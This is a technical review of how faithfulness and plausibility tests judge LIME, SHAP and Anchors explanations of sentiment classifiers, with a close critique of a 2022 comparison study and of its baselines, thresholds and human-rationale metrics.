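Anchors returns {brilliant} or {moving} for the first text. Removing "brilliant" changes nothing because "moving" is still enough, so the anchor fails the removal test. It passes the keep-only test because "brilliant" alone gets the same label. LIME's top two words pass both tests, but if the user had requested only one word from LIME, its explanation would also have failed the removal test.

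The reverse happens with "not bad". Removing "not" flips the label, so the explanation {not} passes the removal test, but "not" alone isn't enough for a positive label. The removal test therefore favours words that are necessary for the label, while the keep-only test favours words that are sufficient for it. An anchor applies only to texts that contain its words, so a low comprehensiveness score doesn't show that it is wrong.

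Any two words from "brilliant and moving" include at least one that guarantees the label, so a random choice of two words always gets a perfect sufficiency of 0. LIME's success on the keep-only test is therefore no better than chance. The removal test is more informative for this text because only one of the three possible pairs passes it.

The keep-only test doesn't quite match the Anchors criterion either. Anchors estimates how often the label stays the same when some of the other words change, whereas the keep-only test removes them all. In the earlier example of a review that repeats "very" five times, the anchor was usually just {good}, although the classifier required both "very" and "good". "Good" alone gets a negative label, so the anchor has the worst possible sufficiency, 1, even though it meets the Anchors criterion.

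Researchers also dispute whether a sufficient set of words counts as an explanation. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) discusses an example from De Cao and colleagues, in which a model decides whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", so it passes the keep-only test, although the model counted every digit. De Cao and colleagues use this example to argue against searching for the words that can be dropped. Hase and colleagues reply that the search found what it was defined to find, and that anyone who dislikes the result should define "used by the model" more precisely and search for that. They seem right about the search, but the example still shows that sufficiency alone is a weak standard for faithfulness.

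### Texts that nobody would write

Both tests run the classifier on texts such as "Spielberg's latest is long but" or "moving". The training data contained nothing like these, so the output may change because the text is strange, or stay the same for no good reason.

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) shows how badly models can behave on texts with words removed. Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Tesla. When they cut the question to "did", the model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, questions for this model shrank to 2.27 words. People scored 31.7 with the shortened questions, compared with 80.6 with the originals.

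"Did" would pass a keep-only test, but it hardly explains why the model chose that answer to the full question. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since training doesn't teach the model to lower its confidence on meaningless input. They chose tasks with a question or a pair of sentences because absurd results are easier to see there, and they report similar results for sentiment analysis. The problem may look less serious in sentiment analysis because a single word like "moving" can be a reasonable basis for a label.

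A sentiment classifier must label every text, even an empty one. If it leans positive on gibberish, almost any explanation of a positive prediction will do well on the keep-only test and badly on the removal test, while explanations of negative predictions will show the opposite pattern. This is a good reason to subtract the empty-text score, as Basu and Chakraborty do, though an empty text is only one kind of strange text.

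Hase and colleagues attribute the simplest version of the objection to Hooker and colleagues, who observed that one can't tell whether performance fell because information was missing or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues find this version too weak. They argue that there is no ambiguity for a particular trained model, because changing the words changed its output, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

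Their own objection is that the scores depend on accidents such as the random starting values of the model's parameters, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. The training data contained no texts with words removed or masked, so it did not determine the model's output for them. As an example, they imagine training BERT to label single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder that never occurred in this training. Every explanation then relies on the model's output for the placeholder, which the dictionary did not determine. Two equally accurate classifiers could get different scores for this reason alone.

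An unscrupulous developer could exploit the same weakness. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports a way to game the two ERASER scores with a detector that recognises which kind of input the model receives. On a task about medical trials, LIME's comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.66, while the model's task score stayed at 58.2. With randomly chosen words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65. A high score is therefore weak evidence if the person reporting it also built the model and had a reason to raise the score.

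### The replies and what they cost

Hooker and colleagues' method, ROAR, removes the top-ranked words from the data and trains a new model on what remains, so the shortened texts are no longer unfamiliar to the model. If accuracy falls, the removed words carried information that the new model couldn't get from the rest. ROAR requires a new model for every share of words removed. As Hase and colleagues point out, it also evaluates a large set of explanations together and can't judge a single one. Moreover, the new model can learn to rely on different words from the original. If "brilliant" and "moving" always occur together, a model retrained without "brilliant" can rely on "moving" and lose no accuracy, even if the original relied on "brilliant".

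A approach that takes less computation is to leave the classifier unchanged and hide words in ways that make the input less unfamiliar to it. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding random words from BERT and RoBERTa, and used the drop in accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered inputs were. Mask tokens and switching off the model's attention to the hidden words did best. With BERT on SST-2, setting the words' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens. Soft masking erases only part of a word's vector, and erases less for words with higher scores. But it requires access to the model's internals, and partly erased vectors are unfamiliar too.

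The best way to remove words also depends on the model. BERT's original training included mask tokens, while GPT-2's didn't. In a small test of GPT-2 on SST-2, Basu and Chakraborty found that one explanation method's win rate was 59.8% when they deleted words but only 12.9% when they replaced them with an "unknown" token.

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the classifier to handle missing words. During training, they add a copy of every text with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and on SST-2 from 92.9% to 92.4%, but it made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words.

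On the 500 shortest SST-2 test texts, LIME's comprehensiveness also fell from 52.4 to 45.8 (in percentage points of probability), and its sufficiency worsened from 2.0 to 5.9. Hase and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are partly inflated, because unfamiliar texts make it easier to push the probability to an extreme. Some of the change could also come from the new models using words differently, which these figures can't rule out. A developer has to decide on this training before deployment, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to check a finished classifier. Basu and Chakraborty make the same complaint about F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before evaluating it.

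The remaining option is to replace words with other words, which gives the classifier something closer to an ordinary sentence. However, the new words also affect the prediction. If "tedious" replaces "moving", the probability may fall because of "tedious". Hase and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with BERT's suggestions and averaging the outputs. Accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best way of hiding words, and the process took over ten times as long. They attribute the loss to unfamiliar input, but misleading replacements could have caused some of it.

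### Deletion against replacement in ICE

Basu and Chakraborty measured how much the choice between deletion and replacement matters. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts per dataset, including SST-2 and the much longer IMDB reviews. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that an explanation method ranked highest. They then either deleted the other tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts, excluding any that gave away a label.

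The table gives percentage win rates against random words for explanations based on attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens.

| Model | SST-2, deletion | SST-2, replacement | IMDB, deletion | IMDB, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 | 52.4 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 | 52.7 | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 75.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 | 59.6 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
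| Mistral | 57.5 | 56.1 | 83.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 49.4 |

On SST-2, deletion gave a higher win rate than replacement for six of the seven models, but the difference exceeded 2 points for only three. For GPT-2 and DeepSeek, the explanations rated "faithful" under deletion but "near-random" under replacement on Basu and Chakraborty's scale. On IMDB, replacement gave the higher win rate for four models, and the gap exceeded 20 points for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, whereas replacement preserves its length.

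Replacing words isn't necessarily a fairer test than deleting them. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, replacement turns "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive". With the same explanation and model, switching from deletion to replacement lowers the share of the prediction kept from 0.79 to 0.39 and the win rate from 92% to 68%. They recommend reporting both results and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation. That is sensible, though two flawed tests can agree and still be wrong. The experiments used attention and gradients, so the size of the gap may differ for LIME, SHAP or Anchors.

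### LIME with rewritten sentences

One can also repair the altered texts earlier, when the method generates its explanation. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps LIME's linear model but uses a large language model to fill the gaps. For each text, it makes 20 patterns of words to keep and words to replace. The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment, writes one fluent sentence for each pattern and must leave the kept words unchanged. Its replacements are meant to preserve the classifier's label in half of the sentences and to change it in the other half. The classifier then scores the sentences, and the linear model assigns the weights as usual.

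An earlier method let a language model paraphrase the whole text freely. Mihaila and colleagues object that a paraphrase can change vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so nobody can tell which change affected the output. Keeping selected words unchanged makes the comparison cleaner, but it requires one request to a large language model per explanation, and the results depend on which language model one uses.

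On 50 SST-2 texts, LIME-LLM had a ROC-AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.510 for standard LIME and 0.529 for the Partition version of SHAP. This score measures plausibility, because it reflects how well the weights separate the words that people marked from the words they didn't, with 0.5 being chance. The paper presents the result as an improvement in fidelity, but the evaluation included no removal or keep-only test, so it doesn't show that LIME-LLM's words had more influence on the classifier.

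LIME-LLM's design may even favour plausible words. When it tries to change the label, it is more likely to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. If a classifier relies on "Spielberg", a procedure that mostly changes "moving" and "brilliant" could easily miss that. The weights also mean something different from LIME's, because replacing "brilliant" with "dreadful" measures the contrast between the two words, while deleting it measures the effect of its absence.

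### Judging deletion by deletion

The standard tests delete words, as LIME and SHAP do, so they may favour these methods over Anchors, which replaces words. Kernel SHAP is the closest match because it gives the most weight to nearly complete and nearly empty copies of the text, which are much like those used in the removal and keep-only tests. If the classifier reacts oddly to shortened texts, LIME and SHAP explanations will reflect those reactions and score higher as a result.

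The explanation and the test can alter the text in the same way if faithfulness only means predicting what happens when words disappear. But then one could drop the explanation methods and search directly for the set of words with the best score. Hase and colleagues did this. On the short SST-2 texts, trying many random sets and keeping the best gave a comprehensiveness of 56.1, compared with 52.4 for LIME and a maximum possible of 56.3. If we want the test to provide independent evidence, the explanation and the test should alter the text in different ways.

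The same experiment shows that a mismatch between deletion and replacement can't be the whole reason why Anchors scores lower than LIME. Hase and colleagues hid words by switching off attention for both methods and for the final scoring, so neither method had the advantage of a familiar kind of alteration. With ordinary classifiers, Anchors nearly matched LIME on sufficiency (3.4 against 2.0, where lower is better) but fell far behind on comprehensiveness (30.0 against 52.4, where higher is better), roughly as one would expect of a method that looks for sufficient words. With classifiers trained on text with missing words, Anchors' sufficiency worsened to 17.7, while LIME's was 5.9. Hase and colleagues limited both methods to about 1,000 runs of the classifier per explanation, which may have cut some of Anchors' searches short.

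## Which method's words kept the classifier accurate in the 2022 study?

LIME's words kept all eight classifiers accurate. El Zini and colleagues explained each classifier's predictions with LIME, SHAP and Anchors, then gave the classifier only the explanation's words and counted how many labels it got right. They ran this keep-only test but no removal test, so their results can show that the words were enough for a label but not that the classifier needed them.

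The eight classifiers are neural networks. CNN-MC is a convolutional network, which slides a small window over the text to detect informative phrases. USE puts convolutional layers on top of the Universal Sentence Encoder, which averages word vectors to represent a whole sentence. bmLSTM is a recurrent network that processes the text in order, one byte (roughly one letter) at a time. The other five are transformers, networks built around attention: BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained for longer), ALBERT (which stores its word vectors more compactly), DistilBERT (a smaller network that learned from BERT) and XLNet (trained to predict words in many orders).

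El Zini and colleagues retrained all eight on IMDB reviews but explained 1,973 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects film reviews. They had also gathered human rationales for these sentences, which average 20.9 words.

LIME and SHAP give words weights. The study apparently kept the words whose weight exceeded a threshold, which was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 for LIME and went up to 0.5 for SHAP. Anchors needed no threshold because its rules come with a confidence close to 1.

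### The scores for each classifier

The table shows the percentage of correct labels at a threshold of 0.1, with averages over the eight classifiers in the last row.

| Classifier | Full text | LIME's words | SHAP's words | Anchors' words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 89.55 | 93.15 | 88.54 | 68.30 |
| BERT | 89.86 | 92.60 | 87.63 | 67.28 |
| bmLSTM | 82.61 | 93.93 | 76.84 | 77.38 |
| CNN-MC | 71.36 | 88.35 | 69.08 | 55.40 |
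| DistilBERT | 88.77 | 91.05 | 88.40 | 63.91 |
| RoBERTa | 90.26 | 88.34 | 88.25 | 82.32 |
| USE | 83.05 | 92.74 | 75.45 | 80.43 |
| XLNet | 90.11 | 92.61 | 87.83 | 71.50 |
| Mean | 85.7 | 91.6 | 82.8 | 70.8 |

On these figures, the classifiers were almost 6 points more accurate with LIME's words than with the full text. SHAP's words lowered accuracy by about 3 points and Anchors' words by about 15.

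RoBERTa is the only classifier that did worse with LIME's words than with the full text, by 1.9 points. With RoBERTa, LIME also led SHAP by only 0.09 points, or about two sentences if the test used all 1,973.

Anchors beat SHAP by 5 points on USE, but by only half a point, or about 11 sentences, on bmLSTM. SHAP ranks second overall because of the transformers, where accuracy averages 88.1% with its words and 70.7% with those of Anchors. On the other three networks the two methods nearly tie, with SHAP averaging 73.8% and Anchors 71.1%. LIME averages just under 92% in both groups.

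The threshold makes little difference. LIME scores change by at most 0.6 points between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and raising the threshold to 0.5 lowers SHAP scores by at most 2 points. This is odd, because a higher threshold should leave fewer words. El Zini and colleagues describe a review that compares watching a film to reading a research paper, for which LIME listed seven words to explain RoBERTa's prediction. Their weights were all below 0.3, so a threshold of 0.3 would remove every word. For reviews like this one, which people can't judge without outside knowledge, SHAP's weights were 0.001 or less.

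The paper doesn't report whether the classifier labeled an empty text in these cases or whether such sentences were excluded from the score. If they were excluded, each method's score covers a different set of sentences, probably those with the clearest sentiment words.

### Fragments and lost negations

El Zini and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose with LIME because the words it selects concentrate the sentiment of the sentence. That could be true, since most of the words in a sentence about a film may describe the plot, and a classifier might do better without them.

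The 2022 study gives two possible reasons for the losses with SHAP and Anchors. The classifiers had learned from full sentences, so disconnected fragments may mislead them. Explanations also sometimes omit a negation, which would turn "isn't funny" into "funny".

Neither reason explains the ranking, though. LIME's words are fragments too. For the review about the research paper, they were "tossed, paper, in, like, is, effects and damned". These are out of sentence order, and it is unclear from the study whether the classifier received them that way. USE also lost more accuracy than DistilBERT with SHAP's words (7.6 points versus 0.4) but less with Anchors' words (2.6 points versus 24.9). If fragments as such were the problem, one would expect the same classifiers to do badly with both methods.

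El Zini and colleagues don't count how many explanations left out a negation. Anchors should be fairly safe from this fault. If the classifier labels "isn't funny" negative only because of the "n't", {funny} can't be an anchor, because the label would change in about half of the altered copies.

### Did LIME's words really raise accuracy?

The full-text scores may not be a fair baseline, because El Zini and colleagues describe them as accuracy on IMDB, whereas the explained sentences came from Rotten Tomatoes. The proper baseline would be each classifier's accuracy on the complete Rotten Tomatoes sentences, which they don't report.

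The classifier's accuracy was probably lower. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained ten classifiers on IMDB and tested them on SST-2, whose texts are similarly short. All ten lost accuracy. BERT fell from 91.8% to 87.6%, RoBERTa from 94.3% to 91.0%, a convolutional network from 91.0% to 83.0%, and one recurrent network from 89.9% to 63.7%.

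If the BERT classifier in the 2022 study lost the same 4 points, its accuracy on the full sentences would be about 86%, and SHAP's words would have raised it by 2 points instead of lowering it. RoBERTa's accuracy on the full sentences would be about 87%, so LIME's words would have raised it too, removing the one exception to LIME's gains. The ranking of the three methods would stay the same, because a different baseline would shift all three comparisons equally.

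Another reason CNN-MC's 71.4% baseline looks wrong is that it is almost 20 points below the score Hendrycks and colleagues got on IMDB with a convolutional network that also used word2vec vectors. The retraining may have gone badly, since El Zini and colleagues had to translate some of the old code into a newer version of Python, but this is a guess. LIME's largest gain, 17 points, is therefore on a classifier that may not have been working properly.

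A lower baseline would make LIME's gain bigger, and the gain is already hard to explain. If the chosen words always led to the same label as the full sentence, accuracy wouldn't change, so it can rise only if the words correct some wrong labels. If the table is right, bmLSTM was wrong 17.4% of the time with the full text and 6.1% of the time with LIME's words. Those words must therefore have corrected at least about 65% of its mistakes, and more if they also spoiled any correct labels.

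One possible cause is that the true labels influenced the explanations. LIME explains one class at a time, and the user chooses which. Suppose a simple classifier adds up word weights, and a favourable review contains "charming" (+2) and "tedious" (−3). The total is −1, so the classifier wrongly outputs negative. If LIME explains the true label, positive, it ranks "charming" highest, and the classifier gets the review right when given only that word. If LIME explains the classifier's own output, negative, it ranks "tedious" highest, and the classifier still gets the review wrong.

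Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call this label leakage. They prove that a method with access to the true label can choose words that predict this label better than the full text does:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log F(y \mid x_S)\bigr] > \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log F(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $F(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the true label $y$ given the full text $x$, and $x_S$ is the part of the text the method keeps. In their example, a patient's discharge summary implies a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. The summary contains "denies chest pain", and an explanation that leaves out "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. They also report leakage with popular explanation methods on clinical data.

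Jethani and colleagues also prove that the inequality can't hold if the method chooses words from the text alone. Explaining the predicted class meets this condition, because the prediction depends only on the text. The chosen words can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is for some texts, but they can't do better than the full text on average.

These proofs concern ideal probabilities, but a real classifier can be worse than ideal. Irrelevant words may distract it, as El Zini and colleagues in effect suppose, and removing them could then improve its accuracy without any leakage. The table does provide some circumstantial evidence for leakage. LIME's gains are largest for the three weakest classifiers (17, 11 and 10 points), which had the most mistakes to correct, and its words bring most of the classifiers to nearly the same accuracy. SHAP's words don't do this, although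 SHAP scores words in a similar way. For these three classifiers, the accuracies with LIME's and SHAP's words are 17 to 19 points apart, compared with 5 points or less for the transformers. A difference in settings seems a more likely cause than the difference in arithmetic, but El Zini and colleagues don't report which class either method explained.

El Zini and colleagues also don't say which label they counted as correct, though their wording suggests the true label. If they instead compared each output with the classifier's own prediction for the full sentence, then LIME's 91.6% means that the words it selected reproduced that prediction about nine times out of ten. That result would be believable, but the baseline would then be 100%, so no method could have improved on it.

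Even if the gain is real, it counts against LIME's faithfulness, because words that lead the classifier to correct a mistake don't explain why it made the mistake. El Zini and colleagues conclude that LIME's words can replace the original sentences. That may be useful to someone who only wants a short summary of the sentiment.

### Why Anchors came last

Anchors did not do best in the keep-only test, even though it looks for sufficient words and the test measures sufficiency. As the earlier example of the repeated "very" showed, an anchor's guarantee doesn't cover a text from which all the other words have been removed.

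El Zini and colleagues describe the original version of Anchors by Ribeiro and colleagues, which replaces words with others of the same part of speech. They don't say whether they ran that version or the default "UNK" version. The original always gives the classifier a sentence of normal length. With the "UNK" setting and a two-word anchor in a 21-word sentence, all 19 other words disappear in only one copy out of 524,288. Under either version, Anchors almost never tries the text that the classifier receives in the keep-only test.

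If the guarantee carried over to that test, the anchor's words would change the label in at most about 5% of cases, so accuracy could fall by at most about 5 points. BERT's accuracy fell by 22.6 points and DistilBERT's by 24.9. The mismatched baseline could account for some of these drops, but Hendrycks and colleagues found a drop of only 4 points for BERT.

An anchor can fail the keep-only test even when the review has no repeated words. Suppose a classifier labels a sentence positive if it contains at least two approving words, and one sentence contains six. If Anchors fixes one of these words under the "UNK" setting, the label changes only if the other five all disappear. The chance of that is again 1 in 32, low enough for Anchors to return the single word. In the keep-only test, the classifier then receives only one approving word and outputs negative. LIME would give all six words about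 the same weight, and any two of them would pass the test.

This problem gets worse as a sentence contains more evidence. With five approving words, a one-word rule isn't precise enough, so Anchors adds a second word and the explanation passes, but with six, Anchors stops at one word and the explanation fails. A clearly favourable review can therefore have a less useful anchor than a lukewarm one, at least for the keep-only test.

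Longer anchors would probably keep the classifier accurate. Lopardo and colleagues show a restaurant review whose anchor is {great, not, bad, fine}, and few classifiers would classify those four words as negative.

At the other extreme, an anchor can be empty. If the sentence in the example had ten approving words, a rule with no words would be 98.9% precise. Alibi's documentation allows for empty anchors, whereas Lopardo and colleagues define an anchor as containing at least one word. El Zini and colleagues don't report how often they got an empty one.

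A classifier gives every empty text the same label, which is right about half the time if the two labels are equally common. To explain the whole 15-point loss, empty anchors would have to make up about 42% of all anchors. That seems too many, so short anchors probably account for much of the loss.

The low score therefore means that an anchor's words alone often aren't enough to keep the classifier accurate, though the rules may still be true. Users should know about this limit, because an anchor on a screen looks like a short list of reasons.

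### No comparison with random words

LIME may also have benefited from longer explanations. For the review about the research paper, it chose seven of the sentence's 16 words. The classifier would probably also label the sentence correctly from many random sets of seven words. The study doesn't compare LIME's words with random sets of the same size or report the average length of the explanations, so we can't tell how much of LIME's 20-point lead over Anchors comes from keeping more words.

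Explanations can reach high keep-only accuracy even if they ignore how the classifier uses the text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes explanations of film reviews made from the predicted labels alone. With ten tokens each, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy on EVAL-X, another keep-only measure. That is about the same as SHAP's average in the 2022 study, although the two figures come from different classifiers and reviews. A score in the eighties therefore isn't strong evidence that a method found the words the classifier relied on.

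The study reports no significance tests. With 1,973 sentences, an accuracy near 90% has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so LIME and SHAP are effectively tied on RoBERTa, and the half-point difference between SHAP and Anchors on bmLSTM is probably noise too. The gap between LIME and Anchors is more than 20 points for five of the eight classifiers, which is too large to be due to chance.

The missing settings are a bigger problem than chance. The paper doesn't state how many words LIME could choose or how many altered copies it used. It also doesn't name the version of SHAP, so it isn't clear whether Kernel SHAP or the Partition explainer came second.

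## Which method's words matched the ones people marked?

In the 2022 study, El Zini and colleagues compared each method's words with the words people marked in the same film-review sentences, and report that Anchors scored highest on all eight classifiers. LIME scored lower, although its words had kept those classifiers most accurate. How much this result means depends partly on how many words each method returned and how closely the annotators agreed with one another.

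### What ten data scientists marked

Ten data scientists, aged 21 to 26 and balanced by gender, annotated 1,973 Rotten Tomatoes sentences that were already labelled positive or negative. They listed the individual words that contributed to the sentiment and graded how hard this evidence was to find, from 1 (easy) to 3 (hard), or 4 if the reader needed outside knowledge. "Not even the hanson brothers can save it" got a 4 because the reader has to know who the Hanson brothers are.

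More than one person annotated each sentence, and El Zini and colleagues merged their lists in two ways. The union contains every word that anyone marked, and the intersection contains only the words that everyone marked. For "none of this is very original, and it isn't particularly funny", the union is "none", "original", "is", "n't" and "funny", and the intersection is the same list without "original". The merged lists then went through a correction step, which the paper doesn't describe.

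| Difficulty | Sentences | Words per sentence | Words in union | Words in intersection | Empty intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,535 | 20.1 | 3.4 | 1.07 | 629 |
| 2 | 208 | 24.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 121 |
| 3 | 148 | 23.7 | 2.6 | 0.45 | 102 |
| 4 | 82 | 23.2 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| All | 1,973 | 20.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 934 |

The 82 sentences with a grade of 4 have no rationale by design. Of the other 1,891 sentences, 852 (45%) have no word that all the annotators marked. This share rises from 41% for the easiest sentences to 69% for those with a grade of 3.

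Some of the marked words look wrong out of context. In the positive sentence "The film tunes into a grief that could lead a man across centuries", the annotators marked only "grief". In a negative sentence they marked only "better", because the reviewer was calling a different film better. They chose these words after reading the whole sentence, and would have chosen different words if they had used a dictionary of positive and negative words.

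### Precision, recall and fallout

El Zini and colleagues took their measures from the evaluation of search engines, where a good engine finds the relevant documents and leaves out the rest. Here the explanation takes the place of the search results and the human rationale takes the place of the relevant documents. If $S$ is the set of words in the sentence, $E$ the explanation and $L$ the human rationale, then

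$$\text{precision} = \frac{|L \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|L \cap E|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{fallout} = \frac{|(S \setminus L) \cap E|}{|S \setminus L|}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of words in a set. Precision is the share of the explanation's words that people also marked. This differs from an anchor's precision, which concerns the classifier's label. Recall is the share of the marked words that the explanation contains. Fallout is the share of the unmarked words that the explanation contains, so lower is better.

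In the toy text "brilliant and moving", people marked "brilliant" and "moving". The anchor {brilliant} has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and a fallout of 0. If the user asks LIME for three words, the explanation is the whole text, with a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1 and a fallout of 1. The fallout is 1 because the text has only one unmarked word. In a sentence of 20.9 words with 3.1 marked, one wrong word adds less than 0.06 to the fallout.

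### Measures that other studies use

Many studies combine precision and recall into one number, the token F1 score. Others use intersection-over-union (IoU), also called Jaccard similarity.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|L \cap E|}{|L \cup E|}$$

| Explanation of "brilliant and moving" | Precision | Recall | Fallout | Token F1 | IoU |
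|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {brilliant} | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| {brilliant, moving} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {brilliant, and, moving} | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| {and} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

LIME's padded list scores better than the correct one-word anchor on token F1 and IoU, but worse on precision and fallout. Token F1 and IoU always rank explanations of a single text in the same order, because token F1 equals 2 IoU / (1 + IoU).

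DeYoung and colleagues use a stricter score, IOU F1, which compares passages instead of single words. A passage counts as found only if its IoU with a marked passage exceeds 0.5. If people marked "not particularly funny", then "particularly funny" counts as a match (IoU 2/3) and "funny" doesn't (1/3). Explanations made of scattered words score badly. One of the models they tested on film reviews had a token F1 of 0.322 but an IOU F1 of 0.012.

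The metrics' names can also be misleading. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of hate speech classifiers, defines "IoU-F1" as 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), which for a single text is the same as token F1. But the paper reports an IoU-F1 of 0.141 and a token F1 of 0.504 for the same model, so the IoU-F1 calculation presumably applied the 0.5 threshold mentioned elsewhere in the paper.

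Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of words on which the two lists agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose people mark three words in a 20-word sentence, and a method picks three words, including two that people marked. The lists agree on 18 of the 20 words, or 90%, but mostly because both leave most words out. They would agree on 74.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.61. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) uses kappa to compare people's markings with the words that large language models gave as reasons for their own labels. The values were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English texts.

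All of these measures need a definite set of words, so LIME and SHAP rankings need a cut-off. To avoid choosing one, a study can evaluate the whole ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) comes from moving the cut-off through the ranking and plotting precision against recall at every point. Average precision, which estimates this area, adds up the precision at each cut-off, weighted by the rise in recall. *SCENE* (2024) writes it out in full, and for one text it is

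$$\text{AP} = \sum_{k} (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are the precision and recall of the top $k$ words. If people marked two words and a method ranks them first and fourth, recall rises by 1/2 at the first word, where precision is 1, and by 1/2 at the fourth, where precision is 2/4. The average precision is 0.75. The mean over all texts is the mean average precision (MAP), which Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, computed for film reviews and tweets, among other texts.

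A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of words that people marked, which varies widely between collections. In Atanasova and colleagues' data, people marked 10 of the 20.5 words in an average tweet, so guessing would score nearly 0.5. In the film reviews they marked 56 of 835 words, so guessing would score about 0.07. DeYoung and colleagues tested reviews from the same collection, but random scores got a higher AUPRC of 0.259, probably because their annotators had gone back and marked all the evidence. LIME's 0.280 there was barely better than chance, though it would have been far above chance with a baseline of 0.07.

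These ranking measures don't work for Anchors because the words in an anchor have no order. A study of all three methods therefore has to compare sets of words, and the size of the sets affects the comparison.

### Anchors in front on every classifier

El Zini and colleagues report that Anchors led on all eight classifiers, with both the union and the intersection, and at every level of difficulty. Its scores also varied more than those of LIME and SHAP. The paper plots the scores without giving their values in the text, so it is hard to say how large the lead was.

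The classifier that best matched the words people marked depended on the explanation method. XLNet did best with Anchors, followed by RoBERTa, and RoBERTa did best with SHAP. CNN-MC, the convolutional network that had the lowest accuracy of the eight classifiers, did best with LIME. El Zini and colleagues find that most transformers scored higher than the other networks, and take this as a sign that attention plays a crucial role in matching human reasoning. That seems too strong, because the best classifier under LIME isn't a transformer, and the five transformers differ from the other three networks in much more than attention, including their size and the amount of text they were trained on.

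El Zini and colleagues also report that harder sentences lowered agreement, especially for CNN-MC and USE, though the effect wasn't significant across all methods and classifiers together. Part of the drop may come from the annotators, who marked fewer words in sentences with a grade of 3 and rarely marked the same ones, so any method would have had less to match.

The comparison does not work for sentences with a grade of 4, such as the earlier example that compares watching "queen of the damned" to reading a research paper. Readers understand that the film was boring, but no word in the sentence means "boring", and the annotators marked nothing. Recall is then zero divided by zero, and any explanation that contains words has a precision of 0. RoBERTa still had to label the sentence, and one of the words LIME gave for its prediction was "damned", part of the film's title. If RoBERTa treated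 that word as a sign of a bad review, LIME found a real shortcut, but no comparison with human rationales could count this in LIME's favor.

Anchors may have led because its lists and the human ones both stop early. El Zini and colleagues describe the human lists as judgements of what a sufficient explanation is, and an annotator who has found "incredible" and "subtlety" has little need to look further. Anchors also stops as soon as it has enough words to secure the label. Still, words that are enough for a person may not be enough for a classifier, as *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* points out. El Zini and colleagues give a different reason for the lead, which is that anchors are in harmony with human rationales because they are if-then rules. This doesn't explain much, since the comparison uses only the words and ignores the rule.

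### Long lists and short lists

Explanation length alone could produce much of Anchors' lead in precision. If people mark 3.1 words on average and a method returns ten, its average precision can't exceed about 0.31, whereas a one-word anchor can reach 1.

Suppose LIME ranks a sentence's three marked words first, then adds seven unmarked words to fill its list of ten. Its precision is 0.3, although its average precision is a perfect 1. An anchor of two words, one of them marked, has a higher precision of 0.5. LIME's seven unmarked words would also raise its fallout to about 0.4, compared with about 0.06 for the anchor.

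The one LIME explanation printed in the study has seven words, including "in", "like" and "is". A threshold on the weights would remove such words. El Zini and colleagues used thresholds in their accuracy test, but they don't say whether they did so here. Anchors rarely needs a threshold to exclude these words, because its search looks for words that make the label more secure when fixed, and fixing "in" hardly ever does.

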